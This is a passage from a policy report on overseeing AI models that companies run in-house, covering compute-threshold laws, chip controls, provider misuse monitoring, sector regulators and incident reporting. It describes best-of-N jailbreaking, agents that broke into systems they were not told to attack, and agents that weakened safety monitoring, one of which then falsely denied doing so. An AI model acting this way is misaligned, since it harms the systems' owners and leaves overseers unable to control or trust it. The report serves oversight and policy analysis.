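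The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started training, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, the required computation themselves. That computation includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A bank that fine-tunes somebody else's 10^26-FLOP model has not used that much computation itself, so the most natural reading leaves it out. The law also leaves out a bank that only runs the model.

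The law covers companies that train a frontier model only for their own use. If such a company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

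The plan must cover internal use, including the risk that a model will get around its developer's oversight. The company must normally send the state a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months. It must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and within 24 hours to the relevant authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These rules give New York some information about models that no customer uses.

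A developer has to publish a report on a model only when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. The public would therefore learn less about a frontier model that a company keeps for its own staff.

The rules are also much weaker for a developer with less than $500 million in revenue. It has to report serious incidents but doesn't have to have a risk plan or report regularly on internal use, and the law's main fines apply only to large developers. A start-up with rich investors could therefore train a frontier model for itself and escape most of the law. A large bank would meet the revenue threshold, but it is very unlikely to spend $280 million on a training run.

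New York originally planned to cover distilled models in its RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped them, so a company could train a small model on a frontier model's answers without becoming a frontier developer under the law.

New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. It opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

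California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. The state also requires large developers to file quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that these could become a formality, since companies have to file them even when nothing has changed. Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An audit may matter most for a model that a company uses only internally, because no outside customers could notice its faults.

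### Federal orders and bills

There is no equivalent federal law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order establishing voluntary federal agency reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Because the reviews are voluntary, a developer that trains models for its own use can decline them. Days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would block state laws on AI development for three years. The act would not apply to most companies that only use AI in their daily work, according to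 McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

The text of the FRONTIER Act came out in July and uses the same threshold as the states. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a frontier developer as any entity that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, counting the original run and later substantial modifications. Taken literally, this could include a company that substantially modifies a downloaded model, because the original developer's run would already exceed the threshold. The bill itself (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*) refers to training a model "using" the required computation, which could mean only the company's own computation. New York's wording would be clearer on this point.

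Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills passed committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Another Trump order opposes state regulation of AI, and KPMG found it unclear whether the federal government would use it to challenge the three state frontier laws.

The government can act against AI developers even without a federal AI law. The Institute for Law & AI criticises it for using legal powers not designed for frontier AI against a frontier developer, and for denying the company due process. The institute wants Congress to replace such improvised measures with legislation. Predictable rules might give companies that fear a sudden cut-off one less reason to leave their providers.

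### Chip exports and location checks

Unlike these laws, chip controls restrict equipment regardless of what its owner plans to do with it. The United States decides case by case whether NVIDIA may sell its H200 chips to China. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of the newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

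Congressional leaders want to attach that bill and two others to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last they needed, signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). China had objected to the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

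None of this would stop an American bank from buying a server, but the controls could still affect in-house AI by slowing the Chinese developers whose models Western companies download. If those developers can't get enough chips, their future models may fall further behind the closed ones. But Kimi K2's final training run would have needed only about 1,200 H200s for 100 days, since the H200 has the same peak speed as the H100. The experiments before it would have needed several times more, still a small number compared with a frontier data centre. Export controls are therefore more likely to hold back the largest Chinese models than to end the supply of useful open-weight ones.

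Smuggling weakens the controls, so another of the three bills, the Chip Security Act, would require ways to check where chips are. They could include inspections, statements by companies or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Signals can work by timing. A computer in a known place contacts the chip and measures the delay before the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away:

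(300,000 km/s × 0.01 s) ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests to confirm the remark.

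Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than surprise inspections, so an owner might have time to move smuggled chips. Rehman has no legal training, but the version of the bill quoted in the essay does contain that wording. The bill applies to exported chips and chips moved within a foreign country, so it does not cover a server that stays in Pittsburgh. If a bank in Frankfurt had exported chips, a location check could confirm that they were still in Germany, but not whether the bank was using them to process loan applications or write malware.

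### Renting chips or owning them

Besides a chip's location, a cloud company knows who pays for the account, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, even if the customer encrypts its data. A server with eight H100s running for a month at 30% of peak speed performs about 6 × 10^21 operations, so the company can be confident that a customer renting one such server isn't training a frontier model. The company can also close the customer's account.

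But the bank and a criminal group might each rent eight chips for a month, and their usage records could look the same. To tell them apart, the host would have to inspect what the model was doing, which many customers want to avoid. Checking identities would help a little, although the criminals could use a false name or rent through a reseller, as banned users of Claude have done. They could also divide the work among several hosts.

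The US Commerce Department proposed a stronger system in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. No general requirement of this kind appears to be in force. The proposal would have done little about American customers or small jobs such as fine-tuning.

An organisation that owns its chips has no cloud provider monitoring it. The seller has a record of the purchase, but the buyer can resell the chips or move them. The building and electricity demand of a large cluster reveal its owner, but a server with eight chips fits in an ordinary computer room. Governments could therefore find a company that built a secret frontier data centre far more easily than one that ran GLM-5.3 on its own server.

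Rules for cloud companies could also backfire. If identity checks and reporting applied only to rented chips, people with something to hide would have a reason to buy their own. An honest company might do the same to keep its work private. The cost of buying a few chips is not a great obstacle, so strict checks would probably deter casual misusers more than determined groups.

### What computation thresholds miss

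Researchers raised several objections to computation thresholds before most of these laws passed. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that they rely on a poor measure of danger, because developers can train capable models efficiently with limited computing power. A fixed threshold also loses meaning as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every nine months, as it once did in image recognition, matching a 10^26-FLOP model takes a sixteenth as much after three years:

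10^26 × 2^(−36/9) ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

The new model would fall below both the American threshold and the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The rate may differ for language models, but the direction is the same. The frontier also moves. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still described 10^26 FLOP as above the frontier, although Grok 3 had passed that level the month before.

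*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends using training computation as an initial way to decide which models need closer examination. Supporters of thresholds don't claim that computation measures danger exactly, but a developer can estimate the amount of computation before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. Governments could lower a threshold as methods improve, though each reduction would subject more companies with harmless models to the rules.

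Another objection is that a model's abilities also depend on the computation it uses when answering. A model can reason for longer, or try a task many times and keep the successful attempt. As with Kimi K3's simulated network attack, repeated attempts improve an attacker's odds without adding anything to the training total. Answering takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. On that basis, an agent that produced a million tokens with Kimi K2 would use about 6 × 10^16 FLOP:

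2 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^6 ≈ 6 × 10^16 FLOP

That is less than a hundredth of the fine-tune's computation. Limits on chips can still restrict how many agents someone runs at once, which would hinder an attack on thousands of organisations but won't stop somebody who needs to break into only one.

Small specialised models can also be dangerous. A model trained only to design toxins might need little computation, and its narrow purpose could keep it outside the EU's definition of a general-purpose model. The Commission can designate smaller models, but only if they are general-purpose. Lowering the compute threshold would be a poor solution because it would cover huge numbers of ordinary chatbots and programming tools. Regulators would do better to test for the dangerous ability, but they would first have to know that the model exists.

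Small clusters are the hardest case for compute governance. A criminal group can run GLM-5.3 on a handful of chips, and the bank can fine-tune a smaller model on one. The best reply is that a government could require the base model's developer to test the model before publishing its weights, since that means regulating one developer with many chips rather than thousands of users with a few. But Kimi K2's training used less than a third of the compute set as the EU's systemic-risk threshold and only 3% of the American one. Much of its developer's work also takes place in China, beyond the direct reach of European and American inspectors.

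It can also be hard to prove that a company has crossed a compute threshold. *Data-Centric AI Governance* found in 2024 that most well-known commercial developers did not disclose how much computation they used, so outsiders had to estimate it. New York's law doesn't list this figure among the details that developers must register or publish, although officials can ask for more information. A company that trains in secret therefore decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, and outsiders may not know enough to challenge its decision.

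### How many models will pass the thresholds

The number of models above the thresholds will probably grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that 23 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had counted. The paper's growth rates imply about 77 by the end of 2026. For the end of 2028, it gives these forecasts:

| Threshold | Median forecast | 95th percentile |
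|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, as in the EU's systemic-risk rule | 165 models | 306 models |
| 10^26 FLOP, as in the US state laws | 81 models | 148 models |

Epoch AI's more recent projection is somewhat higher. If the number of models above 10^26 FLOP grows steadily between its figures for the start of 2027 and the start of 2030, there would be about 106 at the start of 2029, which is within the earlier paper's plausible range.

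Regulators could still manage several hundred models. The EU's lower threshold already covers more. When the Commission published its guidelines in 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might qualify, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

The growth will bring some in-house developers under the rules, particularly technology companies that train their own models for products they sell. But even a company that continued Kimi K2's pretraining on a trillion tokens would need to do about 500 times as much training to reach the American threshold through its own training alone. The bank's fine-tune would have to be about five million times larger.

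## What can replace the provider's monitoring?

AI laws leave most organisations that use AI in-house to supervise themselves or to agree on supervision with a supplier. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and its business customers showed how hard it is to reach such an agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI have since designed systems that look for misuse without letting their staff read customers' data.

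### The dispute over 30-day retention

Even under zero data retention, a provider may keep information other than prompts and outputs. Anthropic, for example, keeps its classifiers' results to enforce its usage policy. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew zero data retention for its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and began storing their prompts and outputs for 30 days. The change affected only businesses that had the option, since Anthropic already stored other customers' conversations.

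Anthropic wanted to catch attacks that no single request reveals. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps rewording a forbidden request, perhaps hundreds of times, until one variation gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance, 300 of them have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once:

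1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

A filter that handles each request separately would block nearly all of the campaign's requests, but nobody would notice the campaign. Other attacks are slower. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

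By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one if, for example, an automated system flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access.

Many customers objected anyway. The research firm Forrester pointed out in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements companies had already negotiated. They could keep those terms only by staying on older models. Forrester also noted that the White House had just set up a voluntary scheme for AI companies to share new models with the government. The scheme covered models, not customers' conversations, but a company that already distrusted its provider might not have found that reassuring.

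A consultant whose firm works closely with Anthropic told Forlini that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule. According to Axios, Anthropic had written in August that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success" but was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that Aaron Levie, chief executive of the file-storage company Box, predicted that lost revenue would force Anthropic to change course.

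On 1 September, twelve weeks after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that real-time classifiers still applied to this traffic and that Anthropic could withdraw the arrangement. But Anthropic was still exempting some customers from monitoring it had called essential a few weeks earlier. That may have been a reasonable risk with carefully chosen companies, but it suggests that commercial pressure can weaken a safeguard that depends on one company's policy.

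### How the two systems work

With EFS, the model's prompts and answers go to storage in the customer's own cloud account. The customer can encrypt them with its own keys, decide who may read them and log every access. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of the stored traffic. They look for attempts to develop offensive hacking or biological capabilities, for signs of stolen credentials, and for agents that go beyond what their users intended. When they find a worrying pattern, they create an alert that Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects the alert, looks up the conversations in its own records and decides what to do. On Amazon Bedrock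 and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs these safeguards instead of Anthropic.

OpenAI had previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August. PSP also analyses related conversations in storage that the customer controls, but it notifies OpenAI when it finds a problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer can appeal and choose to share the conversations to support its case.

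OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models. It can then store their content in encrypted logs, normally for automated checks only. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse, its staff may read content that the classifiers flag. OpenAI says it will notify the customer in writing first. This notice is fair to an honest company, but a dishonest one could respond by moving its work to a self-hosted model.

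| | 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing with zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | With Anthropic or the cloud host | In the customer's cloud account | In storage the customer controls |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, or eligible customers that ask to | The customer, if it chooses | The customer |
| What the software looks for | Patterns of misuse across requests | Hacking and biological misuse, stolen credentials, agents exceeding their instructions | Patterns of misuse, repeated probing of safeguards, agents exceeding their instructions |
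| Who receives an alert | Anthropic or the cloud host | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity |
| Who can read the conversation | Approved reviewers, through a logged process | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| Who can act on the alert | Anthropic or the cloud host | The customer | The customer and OpenAI |
| Status in early December 2026 | Default for Fable and Mythos | Public beta for eligible organisations | Available to customers that OpenAI approves |

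Both companies have gone beyond announcing their systems. EFS was in public beta by 25 November on Anthropic's own platform, AWS and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's service to follow. OpenAI's developer documentation lists PSP among its data controls. Neither company seems to have published how many customers use its system or how much misuse it has caught, so it is too early to know whether either system works as well as keeping the data.

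Customers also have to trust the software that reads their data. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks the approach is feasible but hard to verify. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes his summary of the disagreement in August, which was that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case to the customer. With EFS, Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in leaving investigations to the customer.

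### When customers investigate themselves

A bank is often better placed than its provider to investigate an alert, because it knows whether an employee who asked about breaking into a server was running an authorised test. It may also be legally required to keep outsiders from reading the material. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a security group for large American financial firms helped Anthropic decide who would hold the data and when a person could look at it.

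The customer must have enough staff to do this work, however. Suppose a large bank has a million AI conversations a month, of which ten involve serious misuse. The software flags eight of those ten, and mistakenly flags one in every thousand of the others. The bank then gets about 1,008 alerts, and fewer than 1% are real:

8 ÷ (8 + 1,000) ≈ 0.8%

At fifteen minutes each, the alerts would take about 250 hours to review, or one and a half full-time jobs. These numbers are invented, but rare misuse always produces this problem unless the software is extremely accurate. A provider that sees only categories and severities can't tell the eight from the thousand, so it has to restrict many honest customers or wait for more evidence.

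Self-investigation fails when the customer is the offender. The French advertising agency that ran about 70 false news sites would have received the alert about its own propaganda. Under PSP, OpenAI would at least learn that something was wrong, if the software checked for that kind of misuse. Anthropic did not say in its announcement what it would do if a customer ignored an alert. Both companies reduce this danger by offering their systems only to organisations they approve.

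Providers also lose evidence that connects one customer with another. Anthropic's investigators could link the agency's sites partly because they could compare the articles. If those articles had been in several customers' storage, encrypted with different keys, the investigators might have seen several alerts that seemed unrelated. They would also have had less to tell the police or other AI companies.

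The law already makes one exception to zero data retention. OpenAI has to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps suspicious images for human review even for customers with zero data retention. Governments could create a similar exception for evidence of a planned biological attack, but it would be harder to write because a question about a virus, unlike an image that is illegal in itself, usually becomes alarming only in context.

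### What a self-hosting organisation can do instead

EFS and PSP can't monitor a model that runs without a provider, so a bank that self-hosts has to build its own controls. But it can keep complete logs for as long as the law allows and link them to named employees. It can also keep using exactly the version it tested, whereas a customer testing Fable 5 may sometimes get another model's answer. Forrester explains that when Fable blocks a request on a sensitive subject, it can pass the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A self-hosted model changes only when the bank replaces it, so it also doesn't receive the developer's fixes.

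The bank can also inspect the model's internal activity, which providers don't normally expose. For example, it can record the values passing through the network during harmless and harmful requests, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two kinds of request. The probe may detect a harmful request that the bank's text filters miss. But few banks employ people who can build a probe or judge when it has stopped working.

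Testing is easier to start than to finish. If the bank tries 1,000 randomly chosen documents and the model makes no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, with the usual 95% confidence:

(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05

A bank that processed 100,000 documents a month could therefore have up to 300 serious errors a month. The bank also learns little from random samples about how the system would handle an attacker who hides instructions in a loan application, so it needs people to try to break the system.

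The leading developers have published some of their practices, which in-house teams can compare with their own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests and closely monitors them when its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when customers do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company hopes these will grow into safety cases, which are full arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. (Anthropic's alerts have the same name but are something different.) A company like Cursor, which trains for long programming tasks, could reasonably follow the same practice, but it would be excessive for the bank's fine-tune.

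OpenAI also lets outsiders assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. In November 2026 it described a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for secure on-site access, conflicts of interest and publication. An ordinary company could hire an auditor, but no comparable arrangement seems to exist for businesses that self-host.

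Evidence on how well those businesses manage is scarce and mostly indirect, and some of it is discouraging. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported that anyone on the internet could reach about 175,000 computers running Ollama, a popular program for self-hosting models. Many were on home connections, so this is better evidence about hobbyists than about banks. IBM's 2025 survey of 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches found that 13% had a breach involving an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. IBM sells security services, and its survey covered rented AI as well as self-hosted models.

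Anthropic's own cases support this. In one, criminals used a customer's stolen key for about three weeks. Companies that overlook strangers using an account they are billed for may also overlook an intruder on a server that costs the same whether it is busy or idle. The largest banks probably do much better, since they already watch for rogue employees and have staff to review alerts. A medium-sized company that self-hosts to save money is more worrying.

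### What bank and medical regulators look for

Some organisations that self-host, most notably banks, already have supervisors with the power to inspect them. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, or the harm that can follow from wrong or misused model outputs. They wrote it for statistical models such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. Banks were to document how they developed and used each model, have knowledgeable people who had not built it challenge it, and keep checking its results.

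The guidance also covered models that banks bought from vendors, including the need to plan for a model becoming unavailable. It was issued fifteen years before the government order that stopped Fable 5. These methods would help the bank with the loan files check whether the model copies figures correctly or does worse with one kind of applicant. They transfer less easily to a chatbot, because the guidance defined a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates.

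The guidance listed financial loss, bad decisions and damage to a bank's reputation as the possible consequences of model risk, but not catastrophic misuse. An examiner could approve the loan system without asking whether the same model could write a working attack on a hospital. But examiners also review banks' computer security, so they would expect the bank to control who can use the server and to keep records. Those controls could catch a rogue employee even though regulators designed them to protect the bank and its customers.

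Medical regulators have a similarly narrow purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device based on its intended use, so a model for finding tumours in scans is a device, while the same hospital's model for drafting letters usually isn't. Device makers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their product may have caused. These reports can reveal that a model misses tumours, but none would be required if a researcher used the hospital's model to design a toxin, because no patient would have been injured.

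The FDA can approve specified changes to a manufacturer's software in advance if the manufacturer explains how it will test them. This practice would suit in-house AI well. A company that regularly fine-tunes a model could write a similar plan stating which data it may add, which dangerous abilities it will test for afterwards, and what result would make it return to the old version.

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices lets hospitals build devices for their own use without meeting all the requirements for commercial products, provided they don't transfer the device to another organisation and they review experience from its use. This makes sense when the only people at risk are patients whom the hospital already has a duty to protect, but it is a poor precedent for a model that could harm people who have no connection with its owner.

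Supervisors could easily broaden their questions. A bank examiner could ask whether staff can reach the model outside its approved application, whether anyone has tested its hacking ability, and who reviews the logs. But the French agency had no such supervisor, and criminal groups and most software companies don't have one either. Sector regulators can therefore improve oversight where the danger is already fairly low.

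### Who would report a private company's incident?

AI developers have begun to publish cases in which their agents misbehaved. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents along with a new process for reporting problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune.

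Such reports can help others prevent the same failure. For example, any company that trains agents on hacking tasks can learn from OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which explains how the July break-in at Hugging Face happened. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and the models broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack.

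Developers still choose most of what they disclose, and they can be slow to disclose it. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. A self-hosting company should therefore keep its logs where its agents can't change them.

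It is unclear who would publicly report a similar incident at a company that runs its own model. The new state laws require reports only from developers of very large models. American banks must tell their regulator within 36 hours of finding that a computer-security incident has seriously disrupted their business, but that rule might not apply if a bank's agent broke into another company while the bank's own services kept running. The victim could report the break-in but might not know that an AI agent was responsible, let alone which model it used.

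Without shared reports, rare faults are hard to recognise. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. A company that gives it 1,000 tasks a month would see this about once every ten months. A provider with 1,000 customers of that size would see about 100 cases a month. Companies that self-host the same model could get some of that advantage by reporting incidents to a confidential database, as American pilots do with the one NASA runs for aviation safety. They would have little reason to join if every report led to bad publicity or a fine.

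### Closed models in sealed hardware

A developer could also let a customer run a closed model in the customer's own building without handing over usable weights. The developer would send an encrypted copy to a server with protected processors. The server would then produce a signed record of the software it was running, a step called remote attestation. The developer's system would release the decryption key only if the record matched an approved version, which could include classifiers and logging. The weights would be readable only inside the protected hardware.

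The customer's documents would never leave the building, and the developer could still require its safeguards. If the key had to be renewed every month, the developer could also withdraw the model. That would deter some customers, because a government order could cut them off much as one did in June, though with up to a month's delay.

Google has offered its Gemini models on customers' premises since 2025, including in installations with no internet connection. Without a connection, outside monitoring is limited because alerts can reach the developer only if somebody carries them out. For customers that allow a limited connection, sending only the category and severity of each alert, as PSP does, might be an acceptable compromise.

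Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, discusses protected processors and attestation in *Improving Safety with Privacy* as ways to run safety checks in the cloud without giving staff routine access to the data. The same techniques could show a bank what a monitoring program does with its data, which would partly answer Gogia's concern about verification. Tetali also lists remaining problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. For example, an update that fixes a safeguard changes the software's signature, so both sides need a way to approve the new version quickly.

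Physical access is a more serious difficulty. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. They also used such keys to defeat the protection on NVIDIA's AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which is hard to get in a guarded cloud data centre but easy for a customer that owns the building. A frontier model stolen this way could spread as permanently as an open-weight one. Sealed hardware may suit a few closely supervised banks or government agencies, but shipping a developer's best model to thousands of customers would be a large risk.

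### Duties on companies that host open-weight models

Governments could restore some monitoring of open-weight models through the companies that host them. Much open-weight use takes place on rented services such as Fireworks and Together AI, so rules for a fairly small number of hosts would cover a lot of it. OpenAI, which competes with these hosts, has proposed that governments require developers, hosts and users to secure the systems they control. The proposal would not require hosts to look for misuse.

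A fuller duty could require hosts to check who their customers are, run classifiers on requests, look for patterns across sessions and report serious threats. Simple classifiers need not cost much. If a host serves a model with 32 billion active parameters and passes every token through a classifier with one billion, the extra computation is about 3%:

(1 × 10^9) ÷ (3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 0.03

Analysing weeks of related conversations and paying human reviewers would cost more. Small hosts might struggle to do this, but they could buy the service from a specialist or share alerts with one another. A host could also let customers control the encryption keys for their stored data, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, so that a bank could have both privacy and supervision.

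The classifier has to be separate from the model because customers often fine-tune the models they rent, and fine-tuning can remove refusals. The monitoring duty would also need to distinguish hosts that run a model from cloud companies that only rent out chips, since those companies normally can't see prompts. Customers who wanted to avoid monitoring could still rent chips alone or use a host in another country, so duties on hosts would mostly catch people who value convenience over secrecy.

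## What happened when buyers of other dangerous technologies stopped trusting suppliers?

Governments have relied on suppliers to control dangerous technologies before. Until the 1970s, almost every country outside the communist bloc that wanted enriched uranium for a reactor had to buy it from the United States, which could refuse or set conditions. Companies that make DNA to order can also turn away someone who asks for part of a dangerous virus. Some buyers of each product have since started making it themselves. Distrust of suppliers played a large part in the nuclear case and a much smaller one in biology, where laboratories make their own DNA mainly because it is faster than waiting for a delivery.

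### Why a fuel plant can also make bomb material

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, whose atoms split easily, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, and weapons typically use about 90%. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The same plants can make fuel or weapons material (The Diplomat, 2019).

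Most of the work comes early. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Reaching 4.5% means removing about 844 of the others, and going on to 90% means removing only about 148 more. The industry measures this effort in separative work units. If the plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste, a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 units, of which about 147 go into reaching 4.5%:

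147 ÷ 193 ≈ 76%

A large reactor uses about 20 tonnes of uranium fuel a year, enriched to 4.5%, which takes about 125,000 units of enrichment work. The same amount of work could produce about 650 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats about 28 kilograms of this material as enough for one bomb. A plant built to fuel a single reactor could therefore, in principle, supply 23 bombs a year.

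### The American order book closes

In mid-1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission ran out of enrichment capacity to sell. Its plants could serve reactors with a combined output of about 320,000 megawatts. It had signed contracts for about 273,000, and requests for another 91,000 were waiting. Of the 93 waiting requests, 78 came from abroad, according to Congress's audit office, the GAO. The Commission stopped signing long-term contracts, and an official later also attributed the decision to the plants' limits in an account in US Nuclear Regulatory Commission records.

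The government hoped a private company would build another plant for nearly $3 billion. Foreign investors could own shares but not see the secret technology, according to the State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*. Foreign customers hesitated to commit before American ones did, and the company never built the plant. The order book stayed closed for about five years.

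In May 1974, India tested a nuclear explosive using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The U.S. Congress responded with a stricter export law, *Public Law 95-242* (1978), which also promised a reliable supply of fuel to countries that followed policies against the spread of nuclear weapons. The GAO describes this promise as an incentive for them to accept tighter safeguards and not to build enrichment plants too early.

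But the law also applied new conditions to existing customers. A country without nuclear weapons had to open all its nuclear sites to inspection, even if its earlier contract had not required this. The United States had agreed in 1963 to fuel India's Tarapur reactors for thirty years. India refused the new terms, American deliveries ended, and France took over the supply in 1982.

NRC staff warned in 1979 that Europeans saw American policy as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive" and might become more independent. Another NRC memo from that year reports that the United States had lost four contracts with German and Spanish customers, although the reactors involved had been cancelled or delayed. Distrust may therefore have had little to do with those losses.

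### What other countries built, and why

Several countries were already developing their own enrichment before 1974, which makes it hard to blame everything on the closed order book.

| Country | What it built | Role of distrust | Other motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | A military plant in the 1960s, then the Eurodif plant with partners from 1973 | Some, but older than the 1974 closure | Weapons, fuel for its own reactors, exports |
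| Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands | Urenco, a joint company under a 1970 treaty | Some, but older than the 1974 closure | Cheaper technology, exports |
| Brazil | A 1975 agreement with West Germany, then a secret navy centrifuge programme | Strong | Prestige, submarines, rivalry with Argentina, possibly weapons |
| Argentina | A secret plant begun in 1978 and announced in 1983 | Probably strong | Prestige, exports, rivalry with Brazil |
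| Pakistan | Centrifuges based on stolen Urenco designs | Little | Weapons, to match India |

Britain had a much older reason to rely on itself. In 1946, Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, after the two countries had worked on the bomb together. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, recounts this and adds that American secrecy had no demonstrable effect on the Soviet weapons programme.

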